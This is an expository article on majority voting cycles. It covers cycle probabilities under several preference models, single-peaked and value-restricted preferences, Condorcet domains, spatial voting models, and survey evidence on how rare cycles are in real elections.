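P(cycle) = 6(p₁p₂p₃ + q₁q₂q₃)

Three numbers with a fixed total have the largest product when they are equal. The chance of a cycle is also highest when one set of three rankings has all the probability, rather than sharing it with the other set. The maximum is therefore 6 × (1/3)³ = 2/9, the 22% that comes from rotating a single order. Buckley proved this in 1975. Sauermann's formula for larger groups gives a maximum of 37% with five voters and 48% with seven. The maximum first exceeds one half with nine voters, at 57%, though only some cultures reach a chance of one half.

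Even the 19% is more than three times the 5.6% that three voters produce under the impartial culture, and it comes from a culture with no built-in cycle. So the impartial culture does not give an upper bound on how often small groups produce cycles.

The 2/9 ceiling applies only to voters who draw their rankings independently from the same culture, and a person's criteria may not resemble such voters. Each criterion may tend towards its own ranking. If the ranking by price is always ABC, by size BCA and by location CAB, a cycle is certain.

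### Disagreeing by degrees

The perturbed culture is crude because a voter either adopts the shared ranking exactly or ignores it. The Mallows model instead makes a ranking more likely the closer it is to the shared one. A ranking's probability is proportional to e^(−ρd), where d is the number of pairs it orders differently from the shared ranking and ρ measures how closely voters cluster around that ranking. Researchers often use the model to treat votes as noisy estimates of a hidden correct order. When ρ = 0, the model becomes the impartial culture.

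Caizergues and colleagues note that few people had studied Condorcet winners in this model, probably because it is obvious that the option at the top of the shared ranking almost certainly wins in a very large electorate. They found that with three options, each extra voter multiplies the chance that this option fails to win by roughly 1/cosh(ρ/2), apart from a more slowly changing factor. For small ρ this is about e^(−ρ²/8), so the number of voters needed grows as 1/ρ², just as in the perturbed culture it grows as 1/θ².

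At ρ = log 2, the value they use in their simulations, each additional pair out of order halves a ranking's probability, and two thirds of voters prefer the favoured option to its closest rival. With 101 voters, the favoured option fails to be the Condorcet winner only about 0.03% of the time. With three voters, it fails at least 26% of the time, because that is how often it loses to its closest rival. In most of these failures another option wins, and the chance of a cycle among the three options is 3.1%.

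Across the three models, at almost the same average correlation, the frequency of cycles depends heavily on the form the agreement takes. For independent voters from one culture, the expected tau equals the squared population margin averaged over all pairs of options.

| Culture | Expected tau | Chance of a cycle, 3 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Mallows model, ρ = log 2 | 0.17 | 3.1% |
| Perturbed culture, θ = 0.41 | 0.17 | 3.5% |
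| Half ABC, a quarter BCA, a quarter CAB | 0.17 | 18.8% |

The two models with a single shared ranking give similar results, so it hardly matters here whether voters copy the ranking exactly or only approximate it. Rankings in the third model are just as correlated on average, but they come from one loop, and the model produces a cycle more than five times as often.

At the same ρ, voters also agree on a larger share of pairs when the list is longer, because the expected number of pairs out of order grows roughly in proportion to the list's length, while the total number of pairs grows with its square. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) warns experimenters about this and examines a rescaled version of the model that holds the expected share of disagreements fixed.

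The version of the model affects how likely the favoured option is to win. Its lead over the second option stays the same in the original model as options are added, but shrinks towards zero in the rescaled one. This is because disagreement in the rescaled model spreads over long stretches of the ranking, leaving neighbouring options nearly tied. A few voters may then broadly agree on which options are good and bad, yet have no reliable majority for any one option near the top.

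## Which patterns of preference make cycles impossible?

Even if voters disagree sharply, majority voting cannot produce a cycle when their rankings fit certain patterns. This holds for three voters as well as for a million, because it doesn't depend on random differences averaging out. The best-known pattern comes from placing the options on a line.

### Options on a line

The Scottish economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948. They are natural when a group has to settle on a number, and Vlek, in *Duncan Black*, gives the legal school-leaving age as an example. Suppose five people vote on whether that age should be 15, 16, 17 or 18:

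| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 15 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| Second | 16 | 17 | 18 | 16 | 17 |
| Third | 17 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Worst | 18 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 15 |

Each voter likes ages less the further they are from the favourite in either direction, but single-peakedness doesn't determine how a voter ranks ages on opposite sides of the favourite. Voters 3 and 4 both want 17, but voter 3 prefers 18 to 16 and voter 4 prefers 16 to 18.

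The table lists the voters in order of their favourites, so voter 3 is the median voter. Voter 3's favourite, 17, beats every other age. Voter 3 and everyone to the left, whose favourites are 17 or lower, prefer it to 18. Voter 3 and everyone to the right prefer it to 15 and 16. Each group contains three of the five voters, a majority.

The same argument works for any odd number of voters and any number of options on a line. Any rival option lies to one side of the median voter's favourite. The median voter and everyone whose favourite is at the same point or on the other side vote against the rival, and together they form a majority. This result is called the median voter theorem.

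Black's result guarantees a Condorcet winner but doesn't rule out a cycle among the other options. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, exclude one by removing the winner and applying the theorem again. This works because the voters' preferences over the remaining options are still single-peaked on the same line. Without 17, the five favourites are 15, 16, 18, 16 and 18, so the median, 16, wins. Without 16 as well, three voters prefer 18 to 15. Each winner beats every option left after its removal, so the majority ranking is 17, 16, 18, 15, with no cycle.

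None of the five voters holds that ranking. The median voter can change from one round to the next, so the group's order may be one that nobody submitted, but it is always single-peaked on the same line. An even number of voters can produce ties, but strict majorities still cannot form a cycle.

### How few rankings qualify

To count the single-peaked rankings on a given line, start from the bottom. Last place must go to one of the two ends of the line. Once that option is gone, the next-to-last place must go to one of the two ends of what is left, and so on until a single option remains. With m options there are m − 1 such choices, which makes 2^(m−1) rankings out of a possible m!. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, use these shares to show how demanding the condition is:

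| Options | Single-peaked rankings | All rankings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 33% |
| 5 | 16 | 120 | 13% |
| 6 | 32 | 720 | 4% |
| 7 | 64 | 5,040 | 1% |

Single-peakedness guarantees that there is no cycle only if every voter's ranking fits the same line. If five voters rank four options at random, the chance that all five rankings fit a given line is one third to the fifth power, or 0.4%. Four options allow 12 different lines, counting a line and its reverse as one, so the chance that the rankings all fit any one line is below 5%. Yet five random voters have a Condorcet winner among four options 86% of the time, so most profiles that have a winner are not single-peaked.

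### Never last, never first or never in the middle

Single-peakedness prevents cycles because, of any three options on a line, no voter ranks the middle one last. In 1966 the economist Amartya Sen proposed a more general condition, value restriction. It requires every set of three options to include one that no voter ranks last among the three, one that no voter ranks first, or one that no voter ranks in the middle.

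To see why this works, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Any two majorities of the same electorate share at least one voter, and this is enough to show that voters must put B in all three positions:

- The majorities for C over A and for A over B share a voter, who must hold the ranking CAB, with B last. If nobody ranks B last, the loop cannot close.
- The majorities for B over C and for C over A share a voter, who must hold BCA, with B first. If nobody ranks B first, the loop cannot close.
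- The majorities for A over B and for B over C share a voter, who must hold ABC, with B in the middle. If nobody ranks B in the middle, the loop cannot close.

The reverse loop is impossible for the same reason. It requires voters with the rankings ACB, BAC and CBA, which also put B last, first and in the middle. The labels are arbitrary, so the argument also applies to A and C.

When nobody ranks B in the middle, every voter puts B either above both of the other options or below both. With an odd number of voters, one of these groups is a majority, so B either wins both of its pairwise votes or loses both. This rules out a cycle, because each option in a three-way cycle wins one vote and loses one.

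An option that nobody ranks last is typically a compromise. An option that nobody ranks first can arise when people want something unpleasant to be far away. If a town must put a polluting factory along a road, and each resident prefers sites further from home, the middle one of any three sites is nobody's favourite. An option that nobody ranks in the middle differs in kind from the other two. Elkind and colleagues give the example of people who choose between cities by first choosing a continent. Someone comparing Calgary with Lisbon and Madrid puts Calgary either above both European cities or below both.

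Someone comparing three homes on several criteria therefore cannot get a cycle if one home is never the worst on any criterion, if one is never the best, or if one is always either the best or the worst. A country cottage might meet the last condition when compared with two similar city flats, because it could be the cheapest and largest but have the longest journey to work.

With exactly three voters or criteria, value restriction is also necessary for avoiding a cycle. If a trio of options violates it, some three voters must hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, or those of the reverse loop. When there are only three voters, these are all the rankings, so majority voting produces a cycle. Three random rankings of three options fit some line 78% of the time. Adding the profiles in which some option is never first or never in the middle raises this to 94.4%, which is exactly how often three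 random voters avoid a cycle.

Even if every trio contains an option that nobody ranks last, there may be no single line that fits everyone, because different trios can satisfy the condition in different ways. Elkind and colleagues show this with a counterexample to Feld and Grofman's claim that such a line always exists. Two voters rank four options ABCD and DBCA. A and D each come last once, so they would have to be the ends of the line. The first voter ranks A and B highest, so B would have to be next to A. The second ranks D and B highest, so B would also have to be next to D. B cannot be next to both, because C must also be between A and D.

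Cycles can also be ruled out by how preferences change along an order of the voters, rather than of the options. Suppose voters are lined up from poorest to richest and, for any two tax rates, the preference between them switches at most once along the line. Such preferences are called single-crossing. For each pair of rates, the median voter agrees with everyone on at least one side, and together they form a majority. The majority ranking is therefore the same as the median voter's ranking, so it has no cycles.

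### Sets of rankings from which no cycle can arise

A Condorcet domain is a set of rankings from which no odd number of voters can produce a majority cycle. A set is a Condorcet domain exactly when it satisfies value restriction. If a set contains rankings that order some trio of alternatives as ABC, BCA and CAB, voters divided almost equally among the three will produce a cycle. An electorate that includes all three rankings may still avoid a cycle if voters with other rankings outnumber those who hold these three.

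For three options, a Condorcet domain can contain at most four of the six rankings. Each of the two possible cycles requires a different set of three rankings, so the domain must leave out at least one ranking from each set. There are nine ways to leave out exactly one from each. As Feld and Grofman's proof implies, these correspond to the nine possible restrictions in which one of the three options never appears in one of the three positions.

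With more options, the largest Condorcet domains are harder to find. They have 9 rankings for four options, 20 for five and 45 for six. Single-peaked domains are smaller, with 2^(m−1) rankings for m options, which gives 8, 16 and 32. These sizes disprove a conjecture from the 1970s by the mathematician Johnson that no Condorcet domain is larger than the single-peaked one.

Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*, report that the exact maximum size of a Condorcet domain is known only for up to eight options. For eight, it is 224 of the 40,320 possible rankings, or about 0.6%. Using a supercomputer, they found the largest known domains for 9 to 20 options and showed that the maximum grows at least as fast as 2.198^m, where m is the number of options. It was already known to grow no faster than some fixed number to the power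 m. The number of possible rankings, m!, eventually grows faster than that, so the largest share of rankings that a Condorcet domain can contain shrinks towards zero as m increases.

The number of rankings in a set is a poor guide to how much disagreement it allows, because the rankings may all be similar. In *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains*, Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026) measured variety by drawing rankings at random and counting how many pairs of options each one ordered differently from the closest permitted ranking. Their index is 0 if only one ranking is permitted and 1 if all are. For six options, they examined all 256,895 Condorcet domains in which adding any other ranking would make a cycle possible, counting domains that differ only in the options' labels as one.

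The index averaged 0.495 and varied little between sets (standard deviation 0.021). The largest set, with 45 rankings, scored 0.538. The highest score, 0.649, went to a set with only 32 rankings. On average, a random ranking of six options differs from the closest member of that set on about 2.6 of the 15 pairs, compared with about 3.5 for the largest set. Variety was fairly weakly correlated with size (0.345) and much more strongly correlated with the number of trios in which one option is never ranked between the other two (0.714).

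In the most varied set, every voter takes the options in the same fixed order and places the first at the top or bottom of the ranking, the second at the top or bottom of the remaining places, and so on. In any trio, the option that comes earliest in the fixed order is therefore never ranked between the other two. As options are added, the index for this set falls towards 1/2, which means that a random ranking differs from the closest permitted one on about a quarter of all pairs. Faliszewski and colleagues suspect that no Condorcet domain is more varied, but they have not proved it. The index for single-crossing sets tends to 0, and they believe the same is true of single-peaked sets.

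Voters can have much more freedom if the only aim is to guarantee a Condorcet winner. Suppose everyone must rank one option, D, first or second, and may order the rest freely. A voter can then prefer another option to D only by ranking that option first. So if some option beats D, a majority ranks it first, and it beats everything else too. If nothing beats D, D is the winner. As options are added, the index for this set approaches 1, so almost any disagreement is possible. But the options below the winner can still form a cycle, as they do when three voters rank the options ADBC, BDCA and CDAB.

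### Two dimensions

The median voter theorem does not carry over to options that differ in more than one respect, although one option can still beat all the others. Suppose five households vote on where to build a playground on open ground, and each prefers whichever site is closer to home. One household lives at a central point, and the others live 100 metres to the north, south, east and west of it. The central point beats every other site. Moving the playground away from there brings it closer to at most one of the northern and southern households and at most one of the eastern and western ones. The central household also opposes any move, so at least three of the five vote against it.

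If the northern household moves 10 metres east, the centre loses by three votes to two to a site 5 metres east and 25 centimetres south of it, which is closer to the northern, southern and eastern households. No other site can then beat all the rest. A choice between sites on the same east–west line is a vote in one dimension, and the median household is still level with the centre, so any site off the north–south line through the centre loses to the nearest point on that line. By the same reasoning, any site off the east–west line through the centre loses to the nearest point on that line. Only the centre lies on both lines.

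In 1967 the economist Charles Plott showed that this fragility is general. If exactly one voter's ideal point is at the proposed site, the site can be stable only if the other voters form pairs who want to move it in exactly opposite directions. Their distances from the site don't matter. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) proves a version for a continuous spread of voters, in which the share who want to move the site in any range of directions must equal the share who want to move it in the opposite range. An actual population is extremely unlikely to meet this condition.

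When there is no stable point, majority voting can lead a long way from the centre. Suppose three households live 100 metres apart at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and a playground is planned for the middle, about 58 metres from each. If the current site is reflected across the line through any two homes, its mirror image is as far from each of those homes as the current site is. A point slightly closer to the line than the mirror image is therefore better for both households and wins by two votes to one.

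Three such votes, each won by a different pair of households, can move the playground to about 58, then 100, then 153 metres from the middle. It is then further from all three homes than it was at the start, so in a fourth vote all three households would choose to return it to the middle, completing a cycle.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when voters prefer points closer to their own ideal and no point is stable, the whole space belongs to one cycle. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much weaker assumptions, requiring only that each voter's preferences be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. A sequence of majority votes then connects almost any two points, so whoever sets the agenda can reach nearly any outcome, including one that everybody thinks is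 worse than another available option.

These results assume that someone can propose any point in the space. A short, fixed list of options may not contain the intermediate steps that such a path needs, and may have a clear majority ranking. With a second dimension, three fixed options can therefore form a cycle, but they don't have to.

Even when any point may be proposed, votes lead away from the centre only if the proposals are carefully chosen. Feld, Grofman and Miller showed that an agenda-setter's power depends on the size of the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters in half. A site always loses to one that is closer to the yolk's centre by more than the yolk's diameter. For the three households the diameter is about 58 metres, so no single vote can move the playground outwards by more than that. In their 1990 paper on voting in one's head, Feld and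 Grofman applied the same limit to a person with several ideal points. Such a person never prefers an option that is much further from the centre of those points than its rival.

Requiring a larger majority can also help prevent cycles. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no proposal can win 64% of the vote against the average voter's favourite point. The three households do not meet these conditions, because two thirds of them vote to leave the middle.

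### Options on a circle

Some options, such as the days of the week or the hours of the day, have a natural order but no natural ends. In 2020 the computer scientists Dominik Peters and Martin Lackner defined preferences that are single-peaked on a circle. Each voter's ranking must be single-peaked on the line made by cutting the circle at some point, which can differ between voters. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) gives the example of people in different time zones choosing a time for a video conference.

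Suppose three colleagues in Singapore, London and Los Angeles must choose a winter meeting time from 06:00, 14:00 and 22:00 London time. Each prefers 14:00 local time to 22:00, and 22:00 to 06:00.

| | Singapore | London | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 06:00 | 14:00 | 22:00 |
| Second | 14:00 | 22:00 | 06:00 |
| Worst | 22:00 | 06:00 | 14:00 |

The colleagues in Singapore and Los Angeles prefer 06:00 to 14:00, those in Singapore and London prefer 14:00 to 22:00, and those in London and Los Angeles prefer 22:00 to 06:00. Their votes form a cycle even though they have identical tastes about the local time of day and agree on how the hours are arranged.

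With three options, the circle excludes no rankings. With four or more, it excludes some, but Peters and Lackner proved that any combination of pairwise majority results can still occur. A structure that everyone shares may therefore do nothing to prevent cycles.

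## Is partial or shared structure enough?

No large electorate fits a single line perfectly, and one voter who doesn't fit can be enough to produce a majority cycle. Suppose 50 voters rank three options ABC, 50 rank them BCA and one ranks them CAB. Everyone but the last voter has single-peaked preferences on the line A–B–C. Yet A beats B by 51 to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1, and C beats A by 51 to 50.

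This example, which follows one by Feld and Grofman, works only if two camps are almost equal in size. Usually, voters who don't fit the shared structure are less likely to cause a cycle, because they disagree with one another and their votes partly cancel. How much their votes cancel depends mostly on the number of voters.

### When most voters fit one line

Niemi (1969), in *Majority Decision-Making with Partial Unidimensionality*, tested partial agreement by simulation. He drew rankings of three options from the impartial culture and, for each group, found the line that fitted the most voters. Cycles became rarer as the share of voters who fitted that line rose. For a given share, cycles were also rarer in larger groups.

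Three random rankings fail to fit a common line 22% of the time. Only two of them then fit, and a quarter of those groups have a cycle, which gives the familiar 5.6% overall. Exact counting extends the results to slightly larger groups:

| Voters | Cycles if all but one fit | Cycles if all but two fit | Cycles if all but three fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | – | – |
| 5 | 11% | – | – |
| 7 | 4% | 19% | – |
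| 9 | 2% | 10% | 25% |

A dash marks a case that cannot occur. Group size affects the chance of a cycle even when the share of voters who fit the best line stays the same. When that share is exactly 80%, the chance is 11% in groups of five (four voters fit) and 4.5% in groups of fifteen (twelve fit).

The dashes appear because, with three options, at least two thirds of any group fit some line. A ranking fits a line unless it puts the middle option last. At least one of the three options is ranked last by no more than a third of the voters, and a line with that option in the middle fits everyone else. Finding that 67% of an electorate has single-peaked preferences over three options is therefore not evidence of structure.

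At exactly two thirds, a larger group doesn't make cycles less likely either. Each option is then last for exactly a third of the voters. When A meets B, the voters who rank A last cancel those who rank B last, so the outcome depends on how the remaining third, who rank C last, order A and B. If each third orders its top two options at random, the three pairwise votes are independent coin tosses, and a cycle occurs 25% of the time, whether there are nine voters or 999.

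The middle option, B, has an advantage when more than two thirds of voters don't rank it last. Suppose B is last for 20% of voters, and A and C are last for 40% each. B gets 60% of the vote against A, made up of the 40% who rank A last and about half of the 40% who rank C last. It does equally well against C. In a large electorate a 60–40 lead is safe, so B is the Condorcet winner.

In *Condorcet's Paradox and Anonymous Preference Profiles*, Gehrlein and Fishburn compared Niemi's study with two others that defined similarity differently. In all three, more similar voters produced fewer cycles. They also found that cycles tend to become rarer as the numbers of voters holding each ranking become more unequal, even if one ignores how similar the rankings are.

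### Cancelling opposite rankings

Feld and Grofman argued that Niemi's results don't really depend on how many voters fit a line. A voter who ranks the options ABC and one who ranks them CBA disagree on every pair, so removing both leaves every majority margin unchanged. Repeating this for all opposite rankings leaves voters with at most one ranking from each opposite pair. The number of voters left with a ranking is its net preference, which is the number who started with that ranking minus the number who started with its reverse.

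Take 101 voters who between them hold all six rankings:

| Opposite rankings | Voters | Left after cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| ABC and CBA | 24 and 15 | 9 for ABC |
| BCA and ACB | 20 and 13 | 7 for BCA |
| CAB and BAC | 10 and 19 | 9 for BAC |

None of the 25 remaining rankings puts B last, so they fit the line A–B–C and cannot form a cycle. B beats A by 7 votes, A beats C by 11, and B beats C by 25. The margins are the same in the full electorate, although 23 of its voters rank B last.

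Swapping the last pair gives CAB 19 voters and BAC 10. The remainder is then 9 for ABC, 7 for BCA and 9 for CAB, the three rankings that make up the standard cycle. A beats B by 11 votes, B beats C by 7 and C beats A by 7.

Even these three rankings produce a cycle only if none of them outnumbers the other two combined. If eight more ABC voters joined, ABC would have 17 votes left against 16 for the other two combined. A would then beat C by one vote, and the majority ranking would be ABC.

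Feld and Grofman proved that, leaving ties aside, majority voting produces no cycle if and only if every trio of options meets one of two conditions. Either the rankings left after opposite rankings cancel are single-peaked, or one of them has more votes than the other two together. Different trios can meet different conditions, and they don't all have to fit a single line.

Their example with five options shows how far this is from ordinary single-peakedness. Three voters rank the options ABCED, ABDEC and ACDEB. The majority ranking is ABCDE, although none of the voters is single-peaked on the line A–B–C–D–E, and no other line fits all three. For B, C and D, the second and third voters have opposite rankings, BDC and CDB, which cancel out, so the majority ranking matches the first voter's BCD. In each of the other trios without A, two voters also cancel out and the third voter's ranking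 decides the result. Everyone ranks A first, so A cannot be part of a cycle.

Feld and Grofman complained that several researchers had already proved equivalent results but treated them as technical and of little use in understanding politics. The theorem alone can't show that cycles are rare, because it only restates what a majority cycle is in terms of the votes that remain after cancelling. To predict how often cycles happen, one also has to know which votes usually remain.

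### When a small minority settles the result

Feld and Grofman argued that even very slight coherence should normally be enough to avoid cycles. If most voters rank the options at random, their opposite rankings nearly cancel, so a small group with consistent majority preferences can decide the outcome.

Suppose a million people rank three options at random, and another 20,000 think in left–right terms. The smaller group splits 60–40 on every pair of options, and its majorities form a consistent order, so it contributes a margin of 4,000 votes on each pair. The million random voters typically produce a margin of about 1,000 either way. The chance that they overturn the smaller group's preference on a given pair is about one in 30,000, so the majority order within 2% of voters almost always becomes the majority order overall.

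The 20,000 don't each need to have single-peaked preferences, as long as opposite rankings among them cancel and leave a consistent order. Feld and Grofman suggested that news coverage could help produce that order. If journalists consistently describe politics as a contest between left and right, voters need only recognise the centre candidate slightly more often than chance.

The same proportions have little effect in a small group. With 100 random voters, chance typically produces a margin of about 10 votes, and two like-minded people can add at most two. As with any shared lean, the minority's effect grows relative to chance only as the electorate grows. A 2% minority that splits 60–40 matches the typical chance margin at about 62,500 voters, and reliably decides the outcome only in electorates several times larger.

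Feld and Grofman add that even in small groups, a consistent majority order is quite likely once the coherent minority exceeds a few per cent. That is true, but the minority may not be the cause. Eleven voters with random rankings avoid a cycle among three options 92% of the time, and giving one of them, 9% of the group, a fixed ranking doesn't change that figure. Fixing one voter's ranking also makes no difference in a group of three.

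The argument also depends on the other voters being balanced. Suppose that among the million, 17% hold each of ABC, BCA and CAB, and about 16.3% hold each of the reverse rankings. With this tiny departure from randomness, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A among these voters, each by about 6,700 votes. The coherent minority opposes one of those results, but its 4,000 votes are too few to reverse it, so the cycle remains. Feld and Grofman acknowledge that a consistent outcome is also not guaranteed when there are several small groups, each with a different idea of what counts as left and right.

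### Voters who share a map of the options

People may agree on which options are similar without being able to arrange them on a line. Richards, Richards and McKay (2003) studied voters with this kind of shared understanding in *The probability of collective choice with shared knowledge structures*. Whitman Richards (2005) then examined what happens when it breaks down in *Collective Choice with Uncertain Domain Models*. He represented the shared understanding as a network that links similar options, such as those that differ in a single attribute.

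Each voter has a favourite and prefers options that are fewer links away from it. For most of his simulations, Richards simplified this to three levels: the favourite, the options linked to it, and everything else. A voter is indifferent between options on the same level and abstains from votes between them.

Suppose A is linked to B, C and D, and B and C are also linked to each other. This map allows four types of voter:

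| Favourite | Share of voters | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | B, C, D | – |
| B | 30% | A, C | D |
| C | 25% | A, B | D |
| D | 35% | A | B, C |

A beats B by 45% to 30%, C by 45% to 25% and D by 65% to 35%. A has the fewest first choices but is the Condorcet winner because every other camp puts it on the second level.

Voters who agree on how the options are arranged can still produce a cycle. Suppose five options, A, B, C, D and E, form a ring in that order, with E next to A, and are the favourites of 24%, 21%, 15%, 25% and 15% of voters respectively. Each voter prefers whichever of two options is nearer their favourite, and is indifferent if they are equally near. Then A beats B by 39% to 36%, B beats C by 45% to 40%, and C beats A by 40% to 39%. D and E both lose to A, so there is no Condorcet winner.

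To find out how often this happens, Richards generated maps at random, usually with a one-in-two chance of a link between any two options. He also gave each camp a random weight, drawn evenly from 0 to 1,000. He ran 200 to 500 trials for each setting, with an error of up to about three percentage points, and compared voters who followed the map with voters who did not:

| How people vote | Trials without a Condorcet winner |
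|---|---|
| Every camp follows the same map | Under 5% |
| Each camp has its own fixed map | Up to about 20% |
| Choices below the favourite are haphazard | About 90% with ten options |

The first two rows suggest that sharing a map matters, since the voters are otherwise similar. But both figures are low partly because there are only three levels. If voters didn't distinguish between the first and second levels, the winner of each pairwise vote would be the option that a larger share of voters put on either of those levels. Ranking options by that share can't produce a cycle. Cycles can arise only from the extra votes that people give their favourite over its neighbours.

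On a shared map, these extra votes partly offset each other. If A is close to B, then B is close to A, so each camp favours its own option over the other. When camps have separate maps, one may see a resemblance that the other doesn't, and the extra votes may all go one way. On a long list, differences between scores tend to be large compared with any one camp's extra votes. This would explain why Richards found that winners became more common again on long lists, even when every camp had its own map.

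Strict rankings don't have this protection. Under the impartial culture, a very large group of voters with strict rankings of ten options has no Condorcet winner 49% of the time, compared with the 20% that Richards found for camps with separate maps. The random weights also matter because they make the camps unequal and fix their shares of the vote exactly. The simulations therefore apply to populations that clearly favor some camps over others, and they leave out the sampling error that affects small groups.

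The 90% figure comes from trials with a more extreme kind of disorder, in which a camp chooses afresh each time two options are compared, unless one of them is its favourite. It might therefore prefer B to C, C to D and D to B, which no consistent voter could do. If every pairwise result were an independent coin toss, ten options would have no winner 98% of the time, so 90% is close to what chance alone would produce.

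The camps in these simulations also vote as blocs. If the members of each camp made their random choices independently, those choices would mostly cancel out in a large electorate. First choices would then largely decide the result, and the largest camp's favourite would beat every other option. Random voting is therefore far more likely to produce a cycle when it comes from a few large blocs than when it comes from many separate people. A person's criteria are more like the blocs because there are few of them.

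A single haphazard camp was enough to leave about 12% of trials without a winner when there were four options and four camps. With eight options and eight camps, the figure rose to about 22%, even though the haphazard camp's share of the vote was, on average, half as large.

Richards also let voters choose haphazardly, but only between options on the third level. On a map with many links this hardly mattered, because few options were that far from a voter's favourite. On a sparse map, such as a chain, even a little uncertainty often left no winner. A chain is the closest thing in this model to a left–right line, so the structure that best prevents cycles when everyone follows it can fail when blocs of voters choose haphazardly between options they don't much like.

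### A few candidates in two dimensions

Voters can also share a spatial structure, in which they agree on where the candidates stand but each prefers the candidate closest to their own views. Simulations with a short list of candidates nearly always find a Condorcet winner, even though McKelvey's theorem suggests that majority voting should be chaotic in two or more dimensions.

Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, simulated ten million elections, each with 75 voters and ten candidates. He drew the voters' and candidates' positions from a two-dimensional normal distribution. About one election in 38 (263,777 in total) had no Condorcet winner. Under the impartial culture, nearly half of elections of this size would have none.

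With three candidates and 4,001 voters, failures are rarer still. In *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) simulated 100,000 elections under each of several models. Voters formed one central cluster in some models and were sharply polarised in others. More than 99% of the elections had a Condorcet winner. Some models had only one dimension, where a winner is guaranteed, but two-dimensional elections rarely lacked one either.

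Voters prefer the candidate on their side of the line that runs halfway between two candidates, at right angles to the line joining them. A normal distribution is symmetric, so any line through its centre divides the population in half. The candidate closer to the centre has the centre on their side of the dividing line, and therefore gets more than half the votes. The majority ranking follows the candidates' distance from the centre, so it has no cycles.

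An actual electorate is a sample from this population, so chance can reverse a close result. Suppose two candidates lie at right angles to each other from the centre, at distances of 0.5 and 1, measured in standard deviations of the voters' positions along one axis. About 63% of the population prefers the candidate closer to the centre, who loses only about 1% of the time in a sample of 75 voters. If the second candidate is at 0.6 instead, support for the closer one falls to 53%. The closer one then loses about 31% of the time with 75 voters, but only about once in 5,000 elections with 4,001 voters.

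A reversed result creates a cycle only if it conflicts with the other results, which usually requires a third candidate at a similar distance from the centre. Three candidates placed at random are seldom all at similar distances, but a field of ten is more likely to include three who are, so adding candidates makes cycles more common.

The chains of votes in McKelvey's theorem can pass through any point in the space, including points that no real candidate would occupy. A short list of candidates rarely includes the points these chains need. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, suggests that the usual description of majority rule as chaotic in several dimensions may be exaggerated.

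In *The Geometry of Voting Cycles*, Adams and Adams (2000) extended Feld and Grofman's approach to two dimensions and developed a geometric test for whether a set of candidates produces a cycle. They similarly concluded that consistent majority preferences are "virtually guaranteed" if parties and candidates take realistic positions.

These results depend on how voters are distributed and how they judge candidates. Darlington notes that cycles can occur if the population is lopsided or if voters misjudge where candidates stand. Cycles can also occur in a symmetric population if some voters care more about one dimension and others about another, because they no longer measure distance in the same way. Cycles become less likely when candidates differ in traits that everyone values, such as honesty or competence, because candidates with more of these traits gain support from all sides.

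With very few voters, the symmetry of the wider population does little to prevent cycles. In Darlington's smallest example, candidates A, B and C stand at the points (1, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 1), and three voters stand at (2, 2), (3, 6) and (7, 3). Ranking the candidates by distance gives ACB, BAC and CBA, which form a cycle. The cycle depends on a near-tie, because the first voter is 4.12 units from C and 4.24 from B. A slight move towards B would reverse that preference and make B the Condorcet winner.

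## How rare are cycles in political elections?

Researchers have found very few majority cycles in real political preferences. In surveys, at most about one in a thousand trios of parties or politicians is cyclic. Of nearly 2,000 elections in which voters ranked the candidates, fewer than 1% had no Condorcet winner. By contrast, under the impartial culture, a large electorate would produce a cycle in 8.8% of trios, and a quarter of five-candidate elections would have no Condorcet winner.

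Most elections can't be checked directly for cycles, because a voter who marks one name reveals only a first choice. The evidence therefore comes from surveys, from which researchers can reconstruct rankings, and from elections with ranked ballots.

### 253 elections rebuilt from ratings

The broadest survey evidence comes from *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025). It uses data from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, which asks national samples the same questions after elections. Respondents rate up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings of 424,413 people into rankings, treating equal ratings as indifference and putting any party that a respondent had not rated at the bottom.

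The data cover 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries, up to 2021. Only one, Peru's 2011 presidential election, had a cycle at the top. In a January 2025 draft, Barbaro and Kurella add that two elections had no strict winner because of ties. The published lists show joint leaders in Slovenia in 1996 and Hong Kong in 2012.

Cycles lower in the rankings were almost as rare. The 253 elections contain 8,099 trios of parties or candidates, and five of these trios (0.06%) were cyclic. Four of the five were in elections with a Condorcet winner. The expected number of cyclic trios under the impartial culture is about 710.

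A survey reaches only a small part of the electorate, so a different sample might have given different majorities. To see how much this mattered, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples of the same size from each survey, allowing the same respondent to appear more than once, and recounted the majorities each time. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, none of these samples had a cycle.

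A few elections were less clearly free of cycles. Cycles appeared in 18% of resamples for Peru's 2011 parliamentary election and 11% for Iceland's in 2003. Barbaro and Kurella's supplement lists four more elections above 5%: Hong Kong in 2012, Latvia in 2018, Chile in 2017 and Romania in 2009. Some of these may be ties rather than true cycles, since Hong Kong had joint leaders.

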